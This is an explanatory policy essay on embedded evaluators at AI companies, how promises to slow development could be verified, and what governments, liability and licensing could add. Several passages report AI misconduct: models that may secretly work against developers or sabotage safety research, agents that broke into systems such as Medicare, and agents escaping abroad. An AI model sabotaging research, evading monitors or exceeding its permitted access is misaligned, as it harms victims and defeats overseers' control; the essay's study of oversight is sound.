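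Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators of the break-in, doubts that private channels will be enough. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) says that sharing evidence privately between companies has proved very difficult, and that competitors mainly learn about each other's safety work from published papers and reports. She finds that researchers at AI companies read these publications, but that the publications seldom contain enough practical detail for others to copy the work. She wants companies and outside investigators to publish far more of the underlying evidence.

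### What embedded evaluators can see

Until recently, outsiders mostly tested a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model may do harm inside the company long before customers get it. The danger also depends on things a tester can't learn from the model alone, such as whether anyone responds to an alarm. Apollo Research evaluates AI models and hopes to do embedded evaluations itself, but the summer's incidents support its point.

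Embedded evaluators work inside the company they evaluate. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff company equipment, desks and roughly the access its own risk team has. They can examine how it trains models and whether its safeguards work, and publish their analysis without its approval. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it lets outsiders see the information and publish reasoned conclusions.

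*アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that METR's team can't see customer data, legally privileged material or, usually, the architecture of Anthropic's models. Anthropic withholds the architecture because it seldom matters for judging risk and because evaluators also work with Anthropic's competitors. The team has to keep its work separate from the rest of METR. Anthropic can require METR to remove information in agreed categories and has the final say on what falls into them, but METR may tell readers how much access it had.

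OpenAI announced narrower agreements with four organisations a month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation studies an agreed question, and OpenAI can ask for publication delays as well as redactions.

| Evaluator and host | What it examines | What the host can keep out of print |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Training, safeguards, incidents and the overall level of risk | Information in categories agreed beforehand |
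| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Confidential information, and some of what staff say |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | Confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How good OpenAI's own alignment tests are | Non-public information, and any result about a model used only internally |
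| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Confidential information |

The restriction on Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is the most troubling in the table. Its staff will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they can't publish what they find about it. That matters because the summer's worst incidents involved models under internal test. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its complete findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce will also publish a list of what it asked to see and what OpenAI refused. The pilot lasts six weeks, and Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

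In September, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises OpenAI's choice of evaluators but concludes that its agreements with them do not keep that promise. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord, which requires less than Altman promised. They could still lead to more extensive evaluation, since Transluce expects a broader assessment in early 2027 and Apollo Research's team of six will stay for four months.

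Goodfire will publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, who will use the findings to improve the models. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down, which is at least some evidence of Goodfire's independence.

### Who pays, and does it matter?

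Transluce takes no money from OpenAI, although OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its autumn study of how fast the company was improving its models. According to Bot Mutiny, it did accept free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data.

Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture, which will also evaluate its models. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Anthropic has said that governments or a fund with several contributors should eventually pay for such work, but neither source of funding exists yet.

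Refusing a fee does not make an evaluator fully independent. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few people and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with such close ties to a client would probably have to decline the audit.

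Much of this criticism is fair. An evaluator that publishes harsh findings risks losing the access its work depends on, even if it takes no fee. But Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced the terms, and METR's right to publish without permission has some value. If Anthropic ended the arrangement after a critical report, everyone would see it. More evaluators would also help, because a company could not easily drop them all at once. Anthropic says it wants several with the same access as METR.

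### What METR concluded, and what readers could not see

METR had already shown that it would criticise Anthropic. In May 2026 it reviewed the company's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a "no", and that the survey provided little information about the risk anyway. METR agreed with the conclusion only because of other evidence, some of which appeared after the model's release.

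A second review followed on 20 October. Anthropic had concluded that, as of mid-July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, a reason that weakens as models improve. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, called the company's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

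METR's reviewers read a private version of the report, which included examples of worrying behaviour by Anthropic's models and of how its monitoring had responded. Anthropic had removed these examples from the public version. After seeing them, METR thought models were more likely to sabotage safety research, and the monitoring was weaker, than the public evidence suggested. A Google engineer who read only the public report would have been too reassured. METR recommended that Anthropic publish four of the removed items.

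The reviewers worked only from the report, without the access that Anthropic had announced five days before. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or cut any part of it, but it did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. That is a good sign about Anthropic's conduct, though a veto can influence what people write even if nobody uses it.

Anthropic made much heavier redactions to METR's November study of how fast Anthropic's models were improving, removing most of the key evidence. The terms let Anthropic redact any non-public information, though METR could mark where something important was missing. Brinsa reports that METR acknowledged readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

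Google or OpenAI might accept METR's conclusion about a rival without seeing the evidence if they trusted METR, but they could not learn much from it about making their own models safer. Evaluators can therefore help competitors check one another even when secrecy keeps them from learning from one another.

### Can staff talk to evaluators?

Some important events inside a company, such as a manager ignoring a warning, are never logged. An evaluator usually learns about them from someone who was there. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information.

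The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. According to the Associated Press, Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. The researchers wrote in a letter that they feared OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

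Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what the rules said. A company may have good grounds to dismiss someone who leaks trade secrets, even to a safety organisation. But OpenAI's other staff can't tell either, and after seeing three colleagues lose their jobs in a case involving METR, some may tell evaluators only what is clearly safe to say. The evaluators would not know what they had missed.

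OpenAI's November agreements set clearer but restrictive rules. Apollo Research can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This protects readers from rumors, but it also prevents Apollo from reporting an engineer's disagreement with the company's official account without the company's confirmation or other proof. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

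Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to METR's team as they would to a colleague working on the same risks. Many American airlines go further. They have an agreement with the FAA and their pilots' union under which a pilot who reports an honest mistake usually faces no discipline from the FAA or the airline. An AI developer could likewise promise not to punish staff for anything they tell a contracted evaluator in good faith. The company would risk fairly little, because the evaluator must already keep the company's secrets.

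### How could anyone verify a promise about pace?

Dario Amodei called embedded evaluators the key step in making promises about pace verifiable. Rivals need to learn quickly and reliably whether others are keeping their promises, because a promise that no court enforces is hard to keep when cheating takes long to discover. But an evaluator can check only a specific promise, such as keeping training below a certain amount of computing power until March, and not a vague one like "We will slow down."

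| What to observe | How an evaluator could check it | What it could tell rivals | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power used | Compare records of jobs with the chips the company owns or rents | Whether the total stayed under an agreed limit | Better methods can speed up progress without more chips |
| Training runs | Read schedules and logs, and interview staff | Whether a run above an agreed size began before an agreed date | A company can split or relabel its work |
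| Share of research done by AI | Examine a random sample of projects | A rough range, and whether it is rising | Nobody has an agreed way to measure it |

Computing power is the easiest to verify because it leaves several records. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, which could run for 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the company's logs account for only 64.8 million, the missing 7.2 million equal 10,000 chips running all month. Some chips may have been broken or idle, or there may have been a training run that nobody logged. An evaluator inside the company could find out which. Bills from cloud providers would give a second check.

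Anthropic regards its computing figures as commercially sensitive, but an evaluator could tell Google and OpenAI only whether Anthropic had stayed under the limit, without publishing the figures. MITRE does something similar for airlines. METR already works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. Its team at Anthropic must keep that work from colleagues, but each team could still publish whether the company it evaluates had stayed under the limit.

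A limit on computing power could still miss the acceleration that worries Amodei most, which comes from AI helping with research rather than from extra chips.

Training runs are harder to check than total computing power, because an evaluator has to understand what each run is for. A company could label a run as safety research even though it also makes the model more capable. An evaluator with access to staff and plans has a reasonable chance of noticing this, and would not need to reveal the model's design. It is also useful to know when a new model becomes available to most of the company's employees, a date METR used in its November study. From then on, the model could speed up development of the next one, sometimes long before customers see it. Competitors could work out from this date how far ahead the company was, so the evaluator might have to wait a few months before publishing it.

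The share of research done by AI is the hardest of the three. In September, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development and did none of it entirely on its own, as 春夏冬 notes. The ratings behind that estimate came from Anthropic's own models. Asking staff is not much more reliable. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees said that its best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, while METR estimated that the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as before. An evaluator could judge a sample of projects itself, but OpenAI's figure would be hard to compare with Anthropic's unless both used the same definition. The evidence could also be hard to publish, since a detailed account of how AI speeds up research would show rivals how to do it.

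An agreement on the pace of AI development would need evaluators inside every company that joined it. Four competitors have already let in the same evaluator, though only for a month. In February and March 2026, METR ran a pilot study of AI agents used inside Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* records that all four gave it access to their most capable internal models, which they would not show one another.

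## What can governments add to agreements among firms?

METR could examine four competing developers in early 2026 because all four gave it access. A developer that refuses evaluators or never signs a pledge can catch up while its rivals hold back. Governments can bind such a developer without its consent, at least within their own territory.

### Who is outside the agreements?

Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI developers use, and Meta opposed the standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic wanted. 정 (2026), in *젠슨황·머스크, AI 빅3 주도 '민간 감독 기구' 설립 무산시켜*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the chief executives of Nvidia and Meta, Jensen Huang and Mark Zuckerberg, raised objections with President Trump, as did Elon Musk. They feared that the body would concentrate influence in the three leading companies, and the administration did not take the plan further. Musk objected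 privately even though he had publicly called the original proposal a good starting point in July.

The objection was partly reasonable, but it also suited the companies that made it. A slower race might mean fewer chip sales for Nvidia. Nvidia and Meta also signed a letter in July defending open-weight AI, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*).

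Stan (2026) reports in *‘This is a start’* that Zuckerberg came up with the White House accord of September 2026 and circulated the draft, which set no penalties or timeline. A company that dislikes strict rules can therefore join an agreement and help keep it weak.

Developers of open-weight models are harder to include because their promises have much less effect once they publish a model. Ball (2025) points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that anyone with a model's weights can often remove its safeguards using very little computing power. The developer also usually can't monitor how people use their copies.

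Competition from Chinese companies sets the tightest limit on how long American companies can hold back. According to Parekh, Amodei thinks American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of China. That fits the gap of about eight months between Anthropic's Mythos and the Chinese model GLM-5.3 in exploiting software flaws. If American companies lost 90 days on each new generation of models and Chinese companies lost none, an eight-month lead would run out during the third delay.

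The US and Chinese governments have started to discuss AI. After President Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the US announced an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, and Amodei applauded both. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements. Nothing the two sides have announced limits how fast either country develops AI. The incident channel could still be useful, because an AI agent that escapes in one country can attack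 computers in the other.

### Rules for companies that never signed

The European Union's AI Act covers every developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU and sets stricter duties for developers of the most capable models. It presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers of these models must assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents, even if the models are open-weight.

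A code of practice published in July 2025 describes one way to meet these duties. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it. Meta refused, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and the first list of signatories included no major Chinese developer. The code is "highly contested and non-binding", as the British think tank Chatham House says, but the duties behind it are law, so Meta has to show in some other way that it meets them.

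California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Illinois has also passed a frontier safety law, but Congress has passed nothing comparable. The main bipartisan attempt comes from House members Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, who released a draft in June 2026. They later introduced part of it as the FRONTIER Act, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

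| Rule | Developers with the main duties | Largest fine | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Those offering the most capable models in the EU | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Those above 10^26 operations and $500 million in yearly revenue | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
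| New York RAISE Act | Similar to California's | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Obernolte and Trahan's proposal | Similar to California's | $1 million per violation | Lapses in January unless Congress passes it |

The revenue test in the American rules can miss a developer that gives away dangerous models, because such a developer may earn less than $500 million. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet* explains that Obernolte and Trahan's draft would put some lighter duties on developers with revenue above $50 million. Anthropic's proposal of June 2026 covers companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research, regardless of their revenue, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

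All these laws are weaker abroad. The EU can fine a Chinese company that sells a model in Europe, but it can't stop the company from training one in China, and copies of an open-weight model will cross the border anyway.

### Penalties large enough to matter

A company that breaks a voluntary pledge loses some reputation at most. The fines in the American laws add little to that for a company the size of Anthropic. The EU's maximum fine would be nearly $1.4 billion at Anthropic's recent revenue.

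Even the larger figure may not be enough. If a company can save $2 billion by skipping a two-month delay and thinks it has an even chance of getting caught, the fine would have to exceed $4 billion to make the delay worthwhile. A power to take the model off the market works better here, because the company loses the sales it was trying to protect. The European Commission can demand that a developer withdraw a model from the EU. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act gives a state official a comparable power.

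### Information the companies would rather keep

OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach at least four weeks after recording it. California gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office, and New York will give it 72 hours. Under either deadline, a government would have learned of the breach sooner.

But the Medicare breach might not have counted as a critical incident under California's law. Most of the law's categories involve death, injury or a clear increase in catastrophic risk, and the agent that broke into Medicare caused nothing so serious. Developers also send their reports to California, so Australia might have learned nothing from one. A useful rule would cover break-ins that do little damage, because they can warn of worse ones, and would require the developer to tell the victim.

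Governments need people who can use the information they get. Chatham House says that regulators lack the computing power, expertise and legal authority to evaluate companies' models independently, so they rely on what developers report or volunteer. In 2023, Britain promised its new AI Safety Institute £100 million over two years, less than the major private developers spend in a week. The EU set aside €1 billion to carry out the whole AI Act. More money would help, and so would rules that let regulators use outside testers.

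### What Washington did without a law

In June 2026 the Trump administration tried to get information by agreement and then turned to legal compulsion. An executive order called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to the best models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, then let them return on 1 July. At the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of its model GPT-5.6.

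An October analysis in the legal publication Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice. The Information reported in early November that the administration would not release information on the framework, so rivals and the public could not tell what a company had to do to pass.

The episode shows how much faster a government can act than a group of competitors. No voluntary agreement could have taken Anthropic's best models off the market against its will. The episode also shows why this power needs a statute. The Institute for Law & AI objects to the use of legally questionable powers that were not designed for frontier AI and that give the affected company no due process. A company that can't predict what the government will do also has less reason to invest in meeting a standard.

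### Making firms pay for harm to outsiders

In the earlier example of two competing firms, neither counts the 5 units of harm it does to outsiders by rushing. Liability, the legal duty to compensate people one has harmed, can make firms take that harm into account.

If a firm has to pay for all the harm it does, it earns 13 instead of 18 by rushing alone, and both earn 1 instead of 6 if both rush. They still earn 10 each if both are careful. A promise to be careful then holds even if the firms are much less patient, with a discount factor as low as

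(13 − 10) / (13 − 1) = 0.25,

compared with 0.67 when the firms pay nothing. If the harm were more than 8 units, each firm would do better by being careful whatever its rival did, and they would need no promise at all.

| Share of the harm that firms pay for | Earnings from rushing alone | Earnings if both rush | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 6 | 0.67 |
| One-fifth | 17 | 5 | 0.58 |
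| All | 13 | 1 | 0.25 |

Liability also gives firms a reason to take precautions that mostly protect other people. A firm that had to pay for 3 units of harm would spend 1 unit on extra testing to prevent it, even without an agreement with its rivals. Liability does less to prevent a catastrophe, because a firm can't pay more than it owns.

The EU is about to extend this kind of liability. Under a directive that member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, people harmed by defective software, including AI, can claim compensation without proving that the maker was careless. They must still show that the product was defective and caused the damage, although a court can presume this in complicated cases. The directive protects only individuals, so Hugging Face could not use it to recover the cost of a break-in. In the United States, Democrats plan bills on company liability for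 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026).

### A seat for the public

The drafting of the EU's code came closer to collaborative governance in Ansell and Gash's sense than any of the joint pledges. A public body started the process, and independent experts wrote the text after hearing from about 1,000 participants, including companies, academics and campaign groups. These participants commented on drafts but did not decide what the code said, so even this process may not meet the definition. The AI Act also provides for a panel of independent scientists who can alert the Commission to a dangerous model.

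Giella (2026) reports in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* that American voters passed 46 of 47 local measures restricting data centres in the November 2026 elections. Such measures can keep a data centre out of a town, but they don't affect how carefully OpenAI tests the models that run in other towns. Voters who want a say in that testing need a law that gives someone accountable to them power over it.

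### Three ways to design a law

Proposals for such a law differ mainly in who judges a model and what happens if it fails.

| Proposal | Does every frontier developer have to take part? | Who can stop a model? |
|---|---|---|
| Ball's private regulators | No | Nobody directly, though a developer can lose its certificate |
| Hadfield and Clark's regulatory markets | Yes | A licensed private regulator or the government, depending on the law |
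| Amodei's testing regime | Yes | The government |
| Sanders and Casar's ban | Yes | The law itself, and then a new federal department |

#### Licensed private regulators

In Ball's scheme, the government authorises private bodies to certify that a developer has met a high standard of care. A developer can choose whether to join and which body to use. If it gets a certificate, people harmed by a customer's misuse of its models can't sue it for damages under ordinary injury law. The bodies compete on cost and methods. Ball wants them to examine the whole company, not just one model, partly because developers now change their models almost every week.

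Gillian Hadfield, who wrote with Askell in 2019, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a compulsory version in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would set the result it wants, such as a maximum level of risk, and license private regulators to achieve it. Each AI company would have to hire one of these regulators. The FRONTIER Act resembles this design. The Commerce Department's AI centre, CAISI, would license private auditors to inspect large developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Industry critics say the audits could expose trade secrets.

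The most serious objection is that companies would choose the most lenient regulator, and regulators would compete to be lenient. Supporters reply that the government can withdraw a lax regulator's licence. It could also cancel every certificate that regulator had issued, which would give developers a reason to avoid lax regulators. Anthropic's June proposal goes further by having someone other than the company choose its evaluator. This removes much of the temptation to be lenient, but also most of the competition that Ball wants.

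This reply works better for the compulsory version than for Ball's. Joining makes sense for a developer that expects $80 million a year in lawsuits over misuse and can get a certificate for $50 million. A developer that expects only $20 million would stay out, and that could include an open-weight developer that is hard for injured people to trace or sue. Critics could miss that Ball's scheme protects developers only from claims about misuse by customers, so OpenAI could still face claims over break-ins by its own agents.

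#### Tests with the power to block a model

Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which he published in June 2026, compares frontier models to aircraft, which need official approval before they carry passengers. Every model above a certain amount of computing power would undergo outside tests in four areas:

- hacking
- biological weapons
- loss of control of AI systems
- automated research that could make the other dangers worse

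The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. OpenAI had published its own proposal eight days earlier, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the evaluator in that proposal could not stop a release.

In November, Amodei extended the plan to cover work done inside the companies. A developer would have to assess the risks whenever it started training a frontier model or using one internally, and officials could block the training as well as the release. This is an important improvement because it would cover cases like OpenAI's summer break-ins. Developers would also have to wait before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. Parekh reports that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has so far voluntarily accepted only 14.

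Officials could slow development in two main ways. They could limit the computing power that companies use for research, or they could block new models until safeguards catch up with capabilities. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei is open to both but prefers the second because it rewards companies for building safer technology. That preference seems sound if officials can judge safeguards well, but limiting computing power requires less judgment because they can count chips.

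Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman took a similar position on the same day. They proposed shared safety standards and limits on how smart AI can get, which would change over time.

The hardest objection to Amodei's design is that a government could use its power to block models to punish companies it dislikes. Amodei replies that the law should confine the power to the four dangers and include protections against political favouritism. The export-control action strengthens this reply, because it showed that an American administration can already block models without the limits that a good statute would place on officials.

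Some critics object more to the person making the proposal than to the proposal itself. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Amodei's company is winning the race whose rules he wants to change, and asks whether the industry should police itself. Amodei's design partly answers this objection by giving the final decision to a public authority. Officials would still have to avoid relying on the company's own staff, a mistake aviation regulators made with Boeing's staff on the 737 MAX.

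#### A legal halt

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the strictest proposal in September 2026. Their bill would permanently ban superintelligence, defined as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. It would also pause work on the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, after which developers would need federal approval to deploy such models. Some violations could carry prison sentences of up to 20 years, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill.

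A law that applied equally to every American developer would remove much of the pressure they put on one another, and they could obey it without breaking competition law.

Opponents say China would carry on and take the lead. Sanders replies that the two countries should reach an agreement, as Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev did on nuclear weapons. The comparison gives much more reason to hope that rivals will negotiate than that anyone can check whether they comply. Chatham House thinks China can't accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training methods, and that the US has no incentive to bind its own industry by treaty. Inspectors might instead count chips and measure electricity use, which would reveal less, but neither government has agreed to that.

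A halt doesn't have to wait for a treaty, though. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that it may be good to start with domestic regulation. A short American pause would use up only part of the US lead over China, and the US could offer to extend the pause if China joined. A permanent ban by one country is much harder to defend, because it would eventually leave the most dangerous work to whoever refused to stop.

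Under the bill's definition of superintelligence, a court might also struggle to decide when a system as a whole exceeds human ability, because AI already outperforms people at many mental tasks but remains worse at others.

Of the three designs, compulsory tests with a power to block models fit the present evidence best. They would bind companies that refuse to join an agreement, and officials could pause a particular model without stopping the whole industry. Private regulators could carry out many of the tests. If the tests showed that no developer could control its next generation of models, blocking those models would amount to the temporary halt that Sanders wants.

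### Why the threat of a law matters

An industry regulates itself more seriously when it expects the government to impose a worse rule otherwise. Suppose a law would cost each AI company $300 million a year. If the companies think the law is 60% likely to pass if they do nothing and 10% likely if they show real restraint, that restraint is worth up to $150 million a year to each of them. If the law is only 10% likely to pass when they do nothing, restraint is worth at most $30 million a year, even if it removes the threat completely.

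The economists Kathleen Segerson and Thomas Miceli modeled this bargain in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998). In their model, how much a voluntary agreement achieves depends partly on the strength of the threat of legislation. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), by Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, provides supporting evidence. Firms cut their toxic emissions more where the threat of regulation was greater, using membership of conservation groups as a proxy for that threat. The American nuclear industry's private inspectors likewise had more influence because a federal agency could shut down a reactor.

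The threat of a law doesn't guarantee a good result. In the example, the companies will spend only as much as it takes to make the law unlikely, which may be far less than the public wants. Each company would also prefer its rivals to do the spending.

The threat of federal regulation was weak for most of 2026. The Republican-led Congress declined to restrict AI (AsiaOne, *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress*, 2026). The White House was divided. 정 reports that the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and Bessent wanted stronger oversight, while David Sacks wanted as little as possible and Trump thought existing powers were enough. In *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*, Constantin (2026) found in September that every binding review proposed in Washington had been made voluntary. The companies signed a weak accord later that month, as one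 would expect from firms with little regulation to fear.

The November elections strengthened the threat. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and their leader in the House, Hakeem Jeffries, had already said that AI regulation would be a top priority. About a month after the vote, the companies accepted their first deadlines under the accord. The timing fits the theory, but a White House task force had also been pressing the companies since October, so the election may have had little effect on their decision.

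Trump can still veto a bill, and Democrats would need many Republican votes to override him. The states may therefore be the more credible threat until a new president takes office in 2029. Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would have weakened that threat by barring states for three years from regulating how companies build AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Roll Call reported that Trahan's office described the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized" under the draft. Even if the federal version were as strict as the state laws at first, a state could not respond to a new danger until the three years were up.

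Amodei wants federal law to set minimum standards that states can exceed. Companies would then have to follow several sets of rules, which would cost them money and could contradict each other. But a state could pass a stricter law when a voluntary promise fails, and companies would know that when they made the promise.
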